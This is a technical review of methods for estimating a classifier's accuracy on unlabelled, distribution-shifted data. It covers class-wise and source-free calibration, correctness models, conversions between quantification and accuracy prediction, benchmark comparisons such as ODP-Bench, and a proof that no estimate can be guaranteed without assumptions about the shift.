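| Task and shift | No calibration | One temperature | One per class | MOVAL ensemble |
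|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, synthetic | 17.8 | 14.8 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Heart, real | 15.9 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Prostate, synthetic | 12.7 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Prostate, real | 18.9 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Brain lesions, synthetic | 23.2 | 20.9 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Brain lesions, real | 51.8 | 49.3 | 34.4 | 25.5 |

Calibrating with a single temperature helps little because most of each image is background, which dominates the average confidence. Class-wise calibration removes most of the error in five of the six rows. It fails on real scans of brain lesions, where all the source data came from one scanner and the target data from 12 others. This failure was not apparent from the results on synthetic alterations.

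Li and colleagues assume that calibration transfers to new data, but do not guarantee it. They expect the assumption to hold best when only the way the images are acquired changes, and recommend labelling a small target sample when the shift may be more severe. One warning sign is a large difference between the estimates from different confidence scores. The method needs only about 60 labelled source images per class for stable results, and rare classes can share parameters with others.

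### Calibrating without source data

The owner may have received the trained network without any of its photographs. Even with a few photographs, a threshold is hard to set if the network is accurate, because it makes too few errors to show where errors begin. A network with 95% accuracy makes, on average, half an error on ten held-out photographs.

Khramtsova, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Free Domain-Invariant Performance Prediction*, calibrate on the unlabelled target data instead. They group the target inputs by predicted class and compute the mean logit vector $\mu_i$ of each group. They then treat each class as a Gaussian cloud around its mean, with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, computed from all the target logits, for every class. This is a generative model, because it describes how each class produces its logits. Bayes' theorem gives new class probabilities for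 an input with logits $z$:

$$p(i \mid z) = \frac{\pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_i, \Sigma)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_j, \Sigma)},$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density and the weight $\pi_i$ depends on how close the class's Gaussian lies to the others.

The Gaussians play the role of a temperature. With two equally weighted classes, let $z$ be the difference between their logits. If the groups have means $m$ and $-m$ and a shared variance $v$, the new probability of the first class is

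$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2mz/v)},$$

which is the original formula with a temperature of $v/(2m)$. For $m = 2$ and $v = 5$ the temperature is 1.25, and an input with $z = 2$ gets a confidence of 83%. If the groups move closer together, so that $m = 1$, the temperature doubles to 2.5 and the confidence falls to 69%. A shift that mixes the groups therefore lowers the confidence without any help from labels.

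Khramtsova and colleagues next decide whether to count each prediction as correct. They compute two losses for the input, one with the predicted class as the target and the other with equal probabilities for all classes. For each loss, they measure the size of the gradient, which shows how strongly a training step would change the last layer's weights. They count the prediction as correct if the gradient is smaller for the predicted class, and as an error if it is smaller for equal probabilities. (The inequality is reversed in the paper's final formula, which contradicts the paper's own description.) The predicted accuracy is the share of predictions counted as correct.

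For ordinary softmax probabilities, this rule is the same as a fixed confidence threshold. The gradient's size is proportional to the distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and the answer, so with $K$ classes a prediction counts as correct when its confidence exceeds

$$\tfrac12\left(1 + \tfrac1K\right).$$

The threshold is 0.75 for two classes and 0.57 for seven. In the full method, the gradient also passes through the Gaussians, so the threshold depends on the target data as well.

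Khramtsova and colleagues report that their method clearly beats earlier source-free methods and that, on several datasets, it also beats methods that use all the source data. But the groups come from the network's own predictions, so confident mistakes that form a compact group still count as correct. The method also becomes numerically unstable with many classes and needs an extra normalisation.

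### Learning to predict correctness

A third option is to train a separate model $g$ to predict whether the classifier is right. The owner runs the classifier on held-out photographs, records a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each error, and trains $g$ to predict these values from a set of signals $\phi(x)$. The signals might include the confidence, the entropy, the features or the anchored σ. The average of $g$ over the sketches is the predicted accuracy:

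$$\hat a_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\phi(x_i)).$$

The method is strictly post-hoc, but the photographs must not come from the training set, where the network may make almost no errors.

With enough data, $g$ approaches the probability of a correct answer given the signals on the source data. The estimate is then right if this probability is the same on the target data. Adding signals can help this assumption hold. In the example with front and side views, a model that uses only the confidence predicts 80% for the archive, but one whose signals also distinguish the views predicts the correct 65%.

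Using more signals also requires more errors to learn from, and a classifier with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors on 1,000 photographs. Some sketches may have combinations of signals that no photograph has, and $g$ still returns a number for them. In 2018, Robinson and colleagues trained a network to predict the quality of medical image segmentations. Li and colleagues contrast such a network with MOVAL, whose ensemble needs at most one parameter per class for each method it combines.

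### Converting methods between tasks

Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, compares methods from these three fields, which have developed largely separately. Quantification means estimating how common each class is in unlabelled data. Moreo proves that, with two classes, a perfect method for any one of the three tasks would provide a perfect method for the other two.

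The proofs also show how to convert a real quantifier into an accuracy predictor. The owner splits the archive by predicted class and uses the quantifier to estimate the share of horses in each part. Suppose the network labels 60 sketches as horses and 40 as dogs, and the quantifier estimates that horses make up 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. The expected number of correct answers is 0.8 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 84, so the predicted accuracy is 84%.

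The conversion also works in reverse. If an accuracy estimator predicts 80% for the first group and 90% for the second, the archive should contain 48 + 4 = 52 horses. To turn a quantifier into a calibrator, Moreo sorts inputs into bins by score and uses the quantifier to estimate the share of positives in each bin. A smoothed, rising curve through these shares gives the calibrated probabilities. Averaging a calibrator's probabilities for one class turns it into a quantifier. To predict accuracy, a calibrator must be calibrated separately within each predicted class.

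The equivalence has little bearing on imperfect methods. A perfect quantifier has to be right on every set of inputs, even a set of one sketch, where the share of horses is the label. Real methods make errors that can cancel in one task and add up in another. If a quantifier counts five horses too many among the sketches the classifier labels as horses and five too few among the rest, the total number of horses is right, but the predicted number of correct answers is ten too high.

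Moreo tested the conversions on both kinds of shift. For covariate shift, three language models learned to classify reviews from one of three datasets (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp) as positive or negative. The test samples contained a growing share of reviews from another dataset. For label shift, four kinds of classifier learned from ten tabular datasets, and the test samples had randomly chosen class frequencies.

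The table shows average ranks for accuracy prediction, where lower is better. The study ranked 14 methods under covariate shift and 11 under label shift, so ranks are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Original task | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoC with a fitted regression | Accuracy prediction | 4.70 | 4.17 |
| ATC | Accuracy prediction | 5.03 | 5.65 |
| LEAP | Accuracy prediction | 6.13 | 4.05 |
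| PCC | Quantification | 5.15 | not tested |
| PACC | Quantification | 8.70 | 5.97 |
| TransCal | Calibration | 10.01 | 6.58 |
| LasCal | Calibration | 6.40 | 6.20 |
| Source accuracy, unchanged | Baseline | 6.18 | 7.15 |

PCC estimates the frequency of a class by averaging its predicted probabilities. When converted to predict accuracy, it adds up the probability of "horse" where the network predicts a horse and the probability of "dog" where it predicts a dog. With a decision cut-off of 0.5, this equals average confidence. Under covariate shift, PCC was not significantly worse than DoC or ATC. The average errors were 3.7 points for DoC, 3.8 for ATC and 4.2 for PCC, compared with 5.0 for assuming that accuracy stayed the same as on the source data. These averages include samples with little or no shift, and every method did worse as the share of unfamiliar reviews grew.

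PACC corrects the average probability by assuming label shift. Suppose the network gives "horse" an average probability of .80 on photographs of horses and .20 on photographs of dogs. If the average over an archive is .56, the estimated share of horses is (.56 − .20)/(.80 − .20) = 60%. LEAP also assumes label shift and uses linear equations to estimate how many inputs of each true class receive each predicted class. It ranked first under label shift, and both it and the converted PACC remained stable when the class frequencies changed a lot. Under covariate shift, LEAP was no better than assuming that accuracy had not changed.

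TransCal, a calibrator designed for covariate shift, gave the best estimates of class frequencies under that shift but some of the worst estimates of accuracy. Moreo suspects that its probabilities are right on average over a whole dataset but wrong within the predicted classes, where errors no longer cancel.

Only DoC did well across all three tasks and both shifts. Its regression needs labelled samples that resemble the expected shift. For label shift, Moreo made them by varying the class frequencies of held-out source data, which gave DoC some help because the same procedure produced the test samples. For covariate shift, making such samples would have required labelled target data, so Moreo fitted the regression on random source samples with no shift.

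### Calibrating the accuracy estimator

Calibrating an estimator's output means fitting a curve from predicted to true accuracy. Each labelled dataset supplies one point on this curve, however many images it contains. Fitting a straight line takes at least two datasets with different accuracies, and checking the fit takes more. The datasets should also cover several known kinds of shift, since ten levels of blur show only how the estimator responds to blur.

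Suppose an estimator predicts 90, 80 and 70% on three synthetic versions of the photographs, and the true accuracies are 88, 74 and 60%. The line

$$a = 1.4\,\hat a - 38$$

fits all three perfectly and changes a prediction of 75% to 67%. If the true accuracy on the sketches is 50%, this reduces the error from 25 points to 17. If it is 80%, because the drawings have plain backgrounds and are easy to classify, the correction increases the error from 5 points to 13. The perfect fit on the synthetic sets cannot tell the owner which case applies.

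Testing on more synthetic sets does not remove this risk. On the brain scans, MOVAL's average error over 83 synthetic alterations was 2.1 points, less than a tenth of its error on real scans from other scanners. A better check is to leave a whole kind of shift out of the fitting and test on it. For example, the owner could fit the line on altered photographs and test it on labelled paintings and cartoons before applying it to the sketches.

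Labelling a few sketches would be a more direct check. With 100 randomly chosen sketches and a true accuracy of 70%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points. That is too imprecise to correct an estimator already accurate to within two or three points, but it would usually reveal an error of 20 points.

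## Which estimators are most accurate on real shifts?

Without labelled sketches, the owner has to choose an estimator by how well it did on other shifts. Several recent papers compare estimators on datasets whose labels the researchers hid from the methods. Most include newer methods that work on an ordinary trained classifier.

### Nuclear norm, MaNo and the gradient norm

Put the class probabilities for all $n$ target inputs into a matrix $P$, with one row per input and one column for each of the $k$ classes. High confidence shows in the individual rows, but a network that assigns nearly everything to one class can have confident rows too. The nuclear norm, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested more widely in 2025, rewards predictions that are both confident and varied:

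$$S_{\text{nuc}} = \frac{\lVert P \rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,k)\,n}},$$

where $\lVert P \rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These measure how far the rows extend in each of several perpendicular directions. If all the rows are the same, only one singular value is above zero. If the rows divide among several classes, several are. The denominator keeps the score at or below 1.

Suppose a network classifies four sketches as horses or dogs.

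| Predictions | Average confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Two certain horses, two certain dogs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four certain horses | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Four ties between horse and dog | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As with COT, the nuclear norm's lower score for four images confidently classified as horses is misleading if the archive really contains only horses. To test how much this matters, Deng and colleagues made versions of corrupted ImageNet with unbalanced classes. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC still tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance tested.

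MaNo (2024), short for matrix norm, starts from the logits. It turns each input's logits $z_{ij}$ into positive values $v(z_{ij})$, rescales these to add up to one, and combines the resulting proportions $q_{ij}$:

$$S_{\text{MaNo}} = \left(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} q_{ij}^4\right)^{1/4}.$$

The fourth power gives most of the weight to large proportions, so the score rises with confidence. If the network's ordinary probabilities are far from equal on average, MaNo uses the usual exponential for $v$. Otherwise it uses $1 + z + z^2/2$, which gives less extreme proportions. For logits of 6 and 0, the exponential gives the first class 99.8% and the polynomial gives it 96%. Unlike the nuclear norm, MaNo gives the same score to four certain predictions of "horse" as to two of "horse" and two of "dog".

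Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, measure how much one training step on the target data would change the classifier's last layer. A training step needs labels, so they use the predicted class where the confidence is above a threshold and a random class elsewhere. Their score, GdScore, is the size of the resulting gradient:

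$$S_{\text{grad}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(p(x_i) - \tilde y_i\bigr)\,h_i^{\top} \right\rVert,$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the vector of class probabilities, $\tilde y_i$ is the substitute label written as a vector of zeros with a single 1, and $h_i$ is the feature vector.

If a sketch has a "giraffe" probability of .99 and "giraffe" is its substitute label, the difference for that class is −.01. If the highest probability is .40 and the substitute label is a randomly chosen class with probability .10, the difference is −.90. Uncertain predictions therefore tend to increase the gradient, and a high score suggests low accuracy.

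Xie and colleagues prove that the gradient limits how much the loss can differ between two classifiers, but the gradient in their theorem uses the true labels. Their score assumes that most mistakes have low confidence, so a confident mistake adds almost nothing to the score.

As with the dispersion score, the owner has to fit a line on labelled datasets, such as altered photographs, to convert these three scores into accuracy estimates.

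### ALSA and its anchors

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word "anchor", but its anchors are unrelated to those in Δ-UQ, which are reference inputs. An anchor in ALSA is a learned point in the logit space of a trained classifier, marking a region where the classifier tends to be right or wrong.

Each anchor has a position $a_j$, a peak value $b_j$ that is positive for "right" and negative for "wrong", and a number $v_j$ that controls how quickly its influence fades. For an input with logits $z$, the estimated probability of a correct prediction is

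$$g(z) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\sum_j b_j \exp\bigl(-v_j^2\,d(z, a_j)^2\bigr)\right),$$

where the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability and $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. If one anchor contributes 2 and another −0.5, the total is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. The average over the target inputs is the predicted accuracy.

ALSA learns the anchors from right and wrong predictions on held-out source data, so it is a version of the separate correctness model from the previous section, with the logits as its signals. If a sketch lies too far from every anchor, the sum is close to zero and the sigmoid would give 50%. ALSA replaces this with the accuracy of a random guess, which is 14% for seven classes.

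Liu and colleagues argue that converting logits to probabilities throws away useful information. For instance, logits of (4, 2) and (3, 1) give the same probabilities but point in different directions, so ALSA can treat them differently. But ALSA's cosine distance also loses information. Logits of (4, 2) and (8, 4) point in the same direction, so ALSA treats them the same, even though their ordinary confidences are 88% and 98%.

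### The ODP-Bench comparison

*ODP-Bench* is the broadest comparison so far, and its team developed none of the methods it tests. It applies ten estimation methods to 29 shifted datasets, with shifts that include corruptions, new styles, new backgrounds, other cameras, other hospitals and changes in the people shown. Its 1,444 models include 109 publicly available ImageNet networks and 120 networks for PACS.

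For each dataset, the benchmark ranks the models by true accuracy and by each method's score. It then computes Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. If a method ranks the best of three networks correctly but swaps the other two, the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The benchmark calls a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

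Ranking networks in this way is more useful to someone choosing between them than to the owner, who has just one.

The benchmark's team preferred rank correlation to $R^2$ because a few outliers can inflate $R^2$ and because $R^2$ ignores the direction of a relationship. In one PACS test, a score based on energy, which is computed from the logits, had an $R^2$ of 0.881 but a rank correlation of −0.911, meaning it ranked the networks in almost the reverse of the correct order.

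The table averages the published correlations separately over the four datasets with synthetic corruptions and over the other 25. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often the network makes the same prediction on altered copies of an image. "Agreement" is agreement-on-the-line, and MDE is the energy-based score.

| Method | Synthetic corruptions | Other shifts | Datasets above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
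| ATC | 0.86 | 0.65 | 19 of 29 |
| Agreement | 0.91 | 0.63 | 20 of 29 |
| COTT | 0.91 | 0.54 | 18 of 29 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | 0.75 | 0.47 | 15 of 27 |
| Dispersion score | 0.62 | 0.45 | 7 of 29 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.73 | 0.42 | 7 of 29 |
| MaNo | 0.63 | 0.30 | 4 of 29 |
| COT | 0.76 | 0.29 | 7 of 29 |
| DoC | 0.69 | 0.19 | 5 of 29 |
| MDE | −0.60 | −0.30 | 0 of 29 |

Every method tracks accuracy better on synthetic corruptions than on real shifts, if we correct for the reversed sign of MDE's correlation. Earlier papers tested mainly on synthetic corruptions, so their results probably overstate how well the methods work on real shifts. Reversing MDE's sign would not fully fix it, because its correlation was positive on six of the datasets.

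### Which natural shifts are hard?

The average for natural shifts hides large differences between datasets. The table gives the rank correlations of six methods on some of these datasets, and on corrupted CIFAR-10 for comparison.

| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Neighbourhood invariance | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
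| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Office-Home (four styles) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| PACS (four styles) | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet classes as sketches | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.52 |
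| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | −0.51 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| TerraInc (wildlife cameras) | 0.37 | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| CelebA (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Whether a shift is synthetic is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Nearly all the methods did well on NICO++, although its background changes are natural and varied. *ODP-Bench* suggests that this is because the shift is mostly in the images rather than in how labels depend on them. On small ImageNet images with the most severe synthetic corruptions, however, only agreement and COTT had correlations above 0.7.

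The best method can differ even between two datasets that contain sketches. COTT was the best of the ten methods on ImageNet classes drawn as sketches but seventh on PACS, where agreement was best. The PACS figure averages over all four styles, so it may not apply to sketches alone. PACS is still the closest match to the owner's archive, and agreement needs several networks.

On CelebA, confidence-based methods can rank less accurate models above more accurate ones. The task is to decide whether a person is blond, and the target group consists only of blond men. In the training data, most of the blond people are women and most of the men have black hair, so networks confidently classify many of the blond men as not blond.

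COT and COTT also assume that class frequencies stay nearly the same. In CelebA, everyone in the target group is blond, so as a network labels more of them correctly, its predicted class frequencies move further from the source frequencies, and its estimated error can rise. COT's correlation was −0.92 on CelebA and −0.96 on a similar dataset of birds. Without the three datasets of this kind, COTT would have the highest average on natural shifts, at 0.73, compared with 0.71 for both ATC and agreement.

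The benchmark's team tested five methods on each class of PACS separately to check whether having only one class in the target data was enough to cause these failures. The average correlations stayed between 0.64 and 0.79, which suggests that the main problem for those methods is a misleading association, such as the one between blond hair and women. The five did not include COT or COTT, which need several classes.

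How the networks were trained also affects the results. On PACS, MaNo's correlation rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when the networks were trained with a method meant to improve accuracy under shift. COTT's rose from 0.64 to 0.83 with another such method. ATC, COTT and neighbourhood invariance worked better with networks pre-trained without class labels, but agreement worked best with ordinary supervised pre-training.

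Real shifts may also have several causes at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work on label-free estimation makes strong assumptions about what causes a shift, and it considers cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty. In the owner's archive, for example, the drawings might be both unfamiliar and badly scanned, and a method that copes with either problem alone might fail on both together.

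### Why the nuclear norm does better in another comparison

Deng and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about their own method, the nuclear norm, in 2025. They compared 12 scores on two tasks. In the first, which resembles the owner's, they tested how well each score followed the accuracy of one classifier at a time across many datasets. The nuclear norm had an average $R^2$ of 0.984, ahead of COT at 0.971, ATC at 0.891, MaNo at 0.882 and DoC at 0.865.

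Most of the datasets were synthetic corruptions, including 95 versions of the ImageNet test images. Some of the lower averages were due to one type of network. On corrupted ImageNet, ATC's $R^2$ was 0.977 for a vision transformer but 0.409 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, while the nuclear norm's was above 0.96 for both. But on corruptions that take the depth of a scene into account, ATC's average was slightly higher, at 0.985 against the nuclear norm's 0.975.

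Deng and colleagues also fitted a line to the synthetic datasets and plotted natural datasets against it. They report that the natural datasets lay close to the line with the nuclear norm, but that sketches and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles, lay further from it with ATC and DoC. This is encouraging for the owner, who could fit the same kind of line, but $R^2$ does not give the size of the remaining errors in percentage points.

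The second task was to rank many networks on one dataset, as in *ODP-Bench*. The table compares the rank correlations from the two studies.

| Dataset | ATC, Deng and colleagues | ATC, ODP-Bench | Nuclear norm, Deng and colleagues | Nuclear norm, ODP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.939 | 0.260 |
| ImageNet classes as sketches | 0.981 | 0.961 | 0.975 | 0.500 |
| ObjectNet | 0.962 | 0.794 | 0.952 | 0.674 |
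| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 0.950 | 0.742 | 0.942 | 0.325 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 0.828 | 0.503 | 0.839 | 0.135 |

The test images come from the same collections, so the difference probably comes from the networks. Deng and colleagues used 180 ImageNet networks and 90 vision-language models, whereas ODP-Bench used 109 networks from one software library. Ranking is easier when the networks differ more in accuracy. Training methods that change a network's confidence without changing its accuracy much could also make the nuclear norm's ranking less accurate. Neither study tests these explanations.

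ATC's nearly perfect result on ImageNetV2 may partly reflect its use of the known source accuracy. ImageNetV2's images closely resemble the original ImageNet ones, so networks probably rank in almost the same order of accuracy on both. In ODP-Bench, ATC, agreement and COTT, which all use source accuracy, each had a correlation above 0.98, while the nuclear norm, MaNo and COT, which don't, were each below 0.4. The benchmark doesn't include the simple baseline of ranking networks by source accuracy, so it is unclear how much ATC improves on it.

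### Errors in percentage points

Liu and colleagues report errors, which are more useful to the owner than correlations. They tested ALSA against AC, DoC, ATC and COT, all with temperature scaling, but not against COTT, the nuclear norm or MaNo. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

| Target data | AC | DoC | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected images) | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 1.22 |
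| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 9.46 | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| Amazon reviews | 3.70 | 2.16 | 5.90 | 3.39 | 0.97 |
| MNIST-M (digits on photographs) | 13.27 | 13.44 | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Office-31 (office objects) | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
| Citation network, later papers | 9.06 | 3.67 | 25.31 | 12.09 | 1.30 |

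ALSA did especially well where the other methods had large errors, but ATC was better on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNetV2, and COT was better on corrupted CIFAR-100. When corruption was extreme, ALSA tended to overestimate accuracy.

ALSA may have benefited from the training data, because Liu and colleagues made several of the source datasets unbalanced, with up to 100 times as many images in one class as in another. ALSA can learn to interpret the same confidence differently for different classes, whereas ATC applies a single threshold to all of them. A method that calibrates each class separately, such as MOVAL, would have been a closer competitor.

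For ImageNet, ALSA also had to learn about 20 million parameters (20,000 anchors in a space of 1,000 logits) from at most 50,000 labelled images. This might help explain why ATC, which learns only one threshold, was more accurate on ImageNetV2.

On the citation network, some estimates correlated strongly with the true accuracies but had large errors. The task was to predict the subjects of scientific papers from 2015 to 2020 with classifiers trained on earlier papers. For one graph network, ATC's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true accuracies but were wrong by 19.8 points on average. For another, COT had a correlation of 0.83 and an error of 30.8 points, while ALSA had a correlation of only 0.46 but an error of 2.1 points.

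### Who ran the tests

The table lists the recent comparisons, including two from 2026 that earlier sections described.

| Comparison | Run by | Shifts | Measure | Best method overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODP-Bench*, 2025 | A team with no method in the test | 29 datasets, mostly natural | Rank correlation | ATC and agreement |
| Deng and colleagues, 2025 | Developers of the nuclear norm | Mostly corruptions for one model, mixed for ranking | $R^2$ and rank correlation | Nuclear norm |
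| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Developers of ALSA | Images, reviews and a citation network | MAE | ALSA |
| Xie and colleagues, 2024 | Developers of GdScore | 11 benchmarks with varied shifts | $R^2$ and rank correlation | GdScore |
| Zang and colleagues, 2026 | Developers of POT | Radar echoes from changing seas | Balanced MAE | POT with a threshold |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Developers of MOVAL | Corrupted images and medical scans | MAE | MOVAL |

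In all five comparisons run by a method's developers, their own method came first. Those results may be correct, but researchers are unlikely to publish a method that loses, and they often design it for the kind of shift they test. The independent comparison is therefore more informative. In it, the nuclear norm and MaNo did worse than the older ATC. It tested ten methods, which did not include ALSA or GdScore.

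### Anchoring has not been part of these comparisons

None of the ten methods in *ODP-Bench*, the 12 scores in Deng and colleagues' study or the baselines for ALSA uses Δ-UQ's kind of anchoring. *ODP-Bench* excludes methods that require training additional models, which rules out full anchoring, but it can include agreement because it already has many trained networks for each dataset.

The claim that the 2022 anchoring estimator beats the baselines therefore still rests on tests on PACS and synthetic shifts, against methods that predate COT, the nuclear norm, MaNo, GdScore and ALSA. These shifts are also a narrow test, because several methods that do well on them do badly elsewhere. In ODP-Bench, for instance, agreement had a correlation of 0.91 on PACS but −0.64 on the tissue images.

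G-ΔUQ's published estimation errors are for graph classifiers, and it was compared only with other ways of measuring uncertainty, so these results don't fill this gap. An anchored estimator might still be competitive on natural image shifts. A fair test would have to apply ATC, COTT and the other methods to the same anchored network. Otherwise, a difference in the networks' accuracy could be mistaken for a difference between the estimators.

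### What each method costs

The methods also differ in how much training, computation and source data they need. A forward pass is one run of an input through the network.

| Method | Extra training | Forward passes per target input | Source data for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | None | 1 | None |
| DoC, ATC | None | 1 | Labelled held-out data |
| COT | None | 1 | Class frequencies |
| COTT | None | 1 | Class frequencies and labelled held-out data |
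| Nuclear norm, MaNo | None, apart from a fitted line | 1 | Labelled datasets for the line |
| GdScore | None, apart from a fitted line | 1, plus a gradient for the last layer | Labelled datasets for the line |
| Neighbourhood invariance | None, apart from a fitted line | 1 for each altered copy, plus the original | Labelled datasets for the line |
| ALSA | Anchors for a finished classifier | 1 | Labelled held-out data |
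| Agreement | At least two more models | 1 for each model | Labelled data for training and held-out data |
| Thresholding with Δ-UQ | A new network | 10 to 20 | Training data and labelled held-out data |
| Thresholding with a new anchored head | A new last part of the network | 1 for the backbone, about 10 for the head | Training data and labelled held-out data |

The extra training for ALSA is usually short. It took about five seconds for the office objects, ten seconds for CIFAR-10 and half an hour for ImageNet. GdScore also needs little computation, because it calculates the gradient only for the last layer and never updates the network.

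For a few thousand sketches, even 20 forward passes per image would take little compute, so most of the extra compute for full anchoring goes to training. Replacing only the head greatly reduces the training compute. But no independent test has yet shown that either version predicts accuracy better than ATC, which the owner can run on the existing network in a single pass.

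## Can an estimate made without labels be guaranteed?

The comparisons in the previous section cover only shifts for which researchers had labels. An estimator that did well on all of them could still be far off on the owner's archive. Garg and colleagues proved that no estimator is guaranteed to be accurate unless the owner assumes something about the shift.

### The impossibility result

Suppose the owner had unlimited data, and so knew the source distribution $P_S(x, y)$ and the distribution of target inputs $P_T(x)$ exactly. The only unknown would be $P_T(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given a target input. The result is that, with no restriction on the classifier, its target accuracy is determined if and only if $P_S(x, y)$, $P_T(x)$ and the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $P_T(y \mid x)$.

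Anyone who knows $P_T(x)$ and $P_T(y \mid x)$ can compute the accuracy of any classifier, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose that two versions of $P_T(y \mid x)$, called $P$ and $P'$, both fit everything the owner knows. With two classes, 0 and 1, take a classifier that answers 0 wherever $P$ makes class 1 more likely than $P'$ does, and 1 wherever $P$ makes it less likely. This classifier has a higher error rate under $P$ than under $P'$, and the owner cannot tell from the data which error rate is correct.

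A method that worked for every classifier would therefore need enough information to determine $P_T(y \mid x)$, which is also enough to find the best possible classifier on the target. For one particular classifier, less can be enough. For example, if the network predicts "giraffe" for a drawing that the owner knows is either a dog or an elephant, the owner can tell that the prediction is wrong without knowing which of the two it is.

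### Two worlds with the same sketches

The owner could have the same labelled photographs, the same network and the same 1,000 sketches in two different worlds. If the correct labels matched the network's answers on 900 sketches in one world and only 100 in the other, its accuracy would be 90% in the first and 10% in the second.

Everything an accuracy estimator receives is identical in both worlds. It must therefore return the same number $\hat a$ in both, and

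$$\lvert \hat a - 90 \rvert + \lvert \hat a - 10 \rvert \ge 80,$$

so it is off by at least 40 points in one of them. Answering 50% limits the error to 40 points but is never close.

Representation uncertainty can't solve this problem. The anchored standard deviation σ depends only on the network, the anchors and the sketches, which are the same in both worlds, so every sketch has the same σ in both. Training more networks wouldn't help, because they would learn from the same data, and adding more unlabelled sketches wouldn't help either, no matter how many.

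The second world is probably far-fetched for drawings of horses, but we judge that from knowledge about drawings that isn't available to the estimator. In the CelebA test in the previous section, networks confidently classified many blond men as not blond, which shows that a network can be wrong on a large part of real target data.

### Assumptions that settle the answer

Pure covariate shift and pure label shift each restore a unique answer. The target accuracy can always be written as a weighted average over the source data:

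$$a_T = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{P_T(x, y)}{P_S(x, y)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]\right].$$

The fraction, called the importance weight, makes a photograph count for more if its combination of image and label is more common in the target data than in the source data. The owner can't compute it directly, because $P_T(x, y)$ involves the missing labels. Under covariate shift, $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in both distributions and cancels, which leaves $P_T(x)/P_S(x)$. Under label shift, $P(x \mid y)$ is the same instead, which leaves $P_T(y)/P_S(y)$.

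Take a network that separates horses from dogs using only the viewpoint. It calls every side view a horse and every front view a dog. The owner has 80 labelled photographs:

| | Side view | Front view |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 40 | 0 |
| Dogs | 10 | 30 |

The network is right on 70 of them, or 87.5%. An archive of 100 sketches has 40 side views and 60 front views.

If the shift is pure covariate shift, 80% of the side views are still horses and all the front views are still dogs. The weights are 0.40/0.625 = 0.64 for side views and 0.60/0.375 = 1.6 for front views, and the accuracy is (40 × 0.64 + 30 × 1.6)/80 = 92%.

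If the shift is pure label shift, all horses and a quarter of dogs still appear from the side, so an archive with a share $\pi$ of horses has a share $\pi + 0.25(1 - \pi)$ of side views. This equals 0.40 when $\pi$ is 0.2. The weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for horses and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for dogs, so the accuracy is (40 × 0.4 + 30 × 1.6)/80 = 80%.

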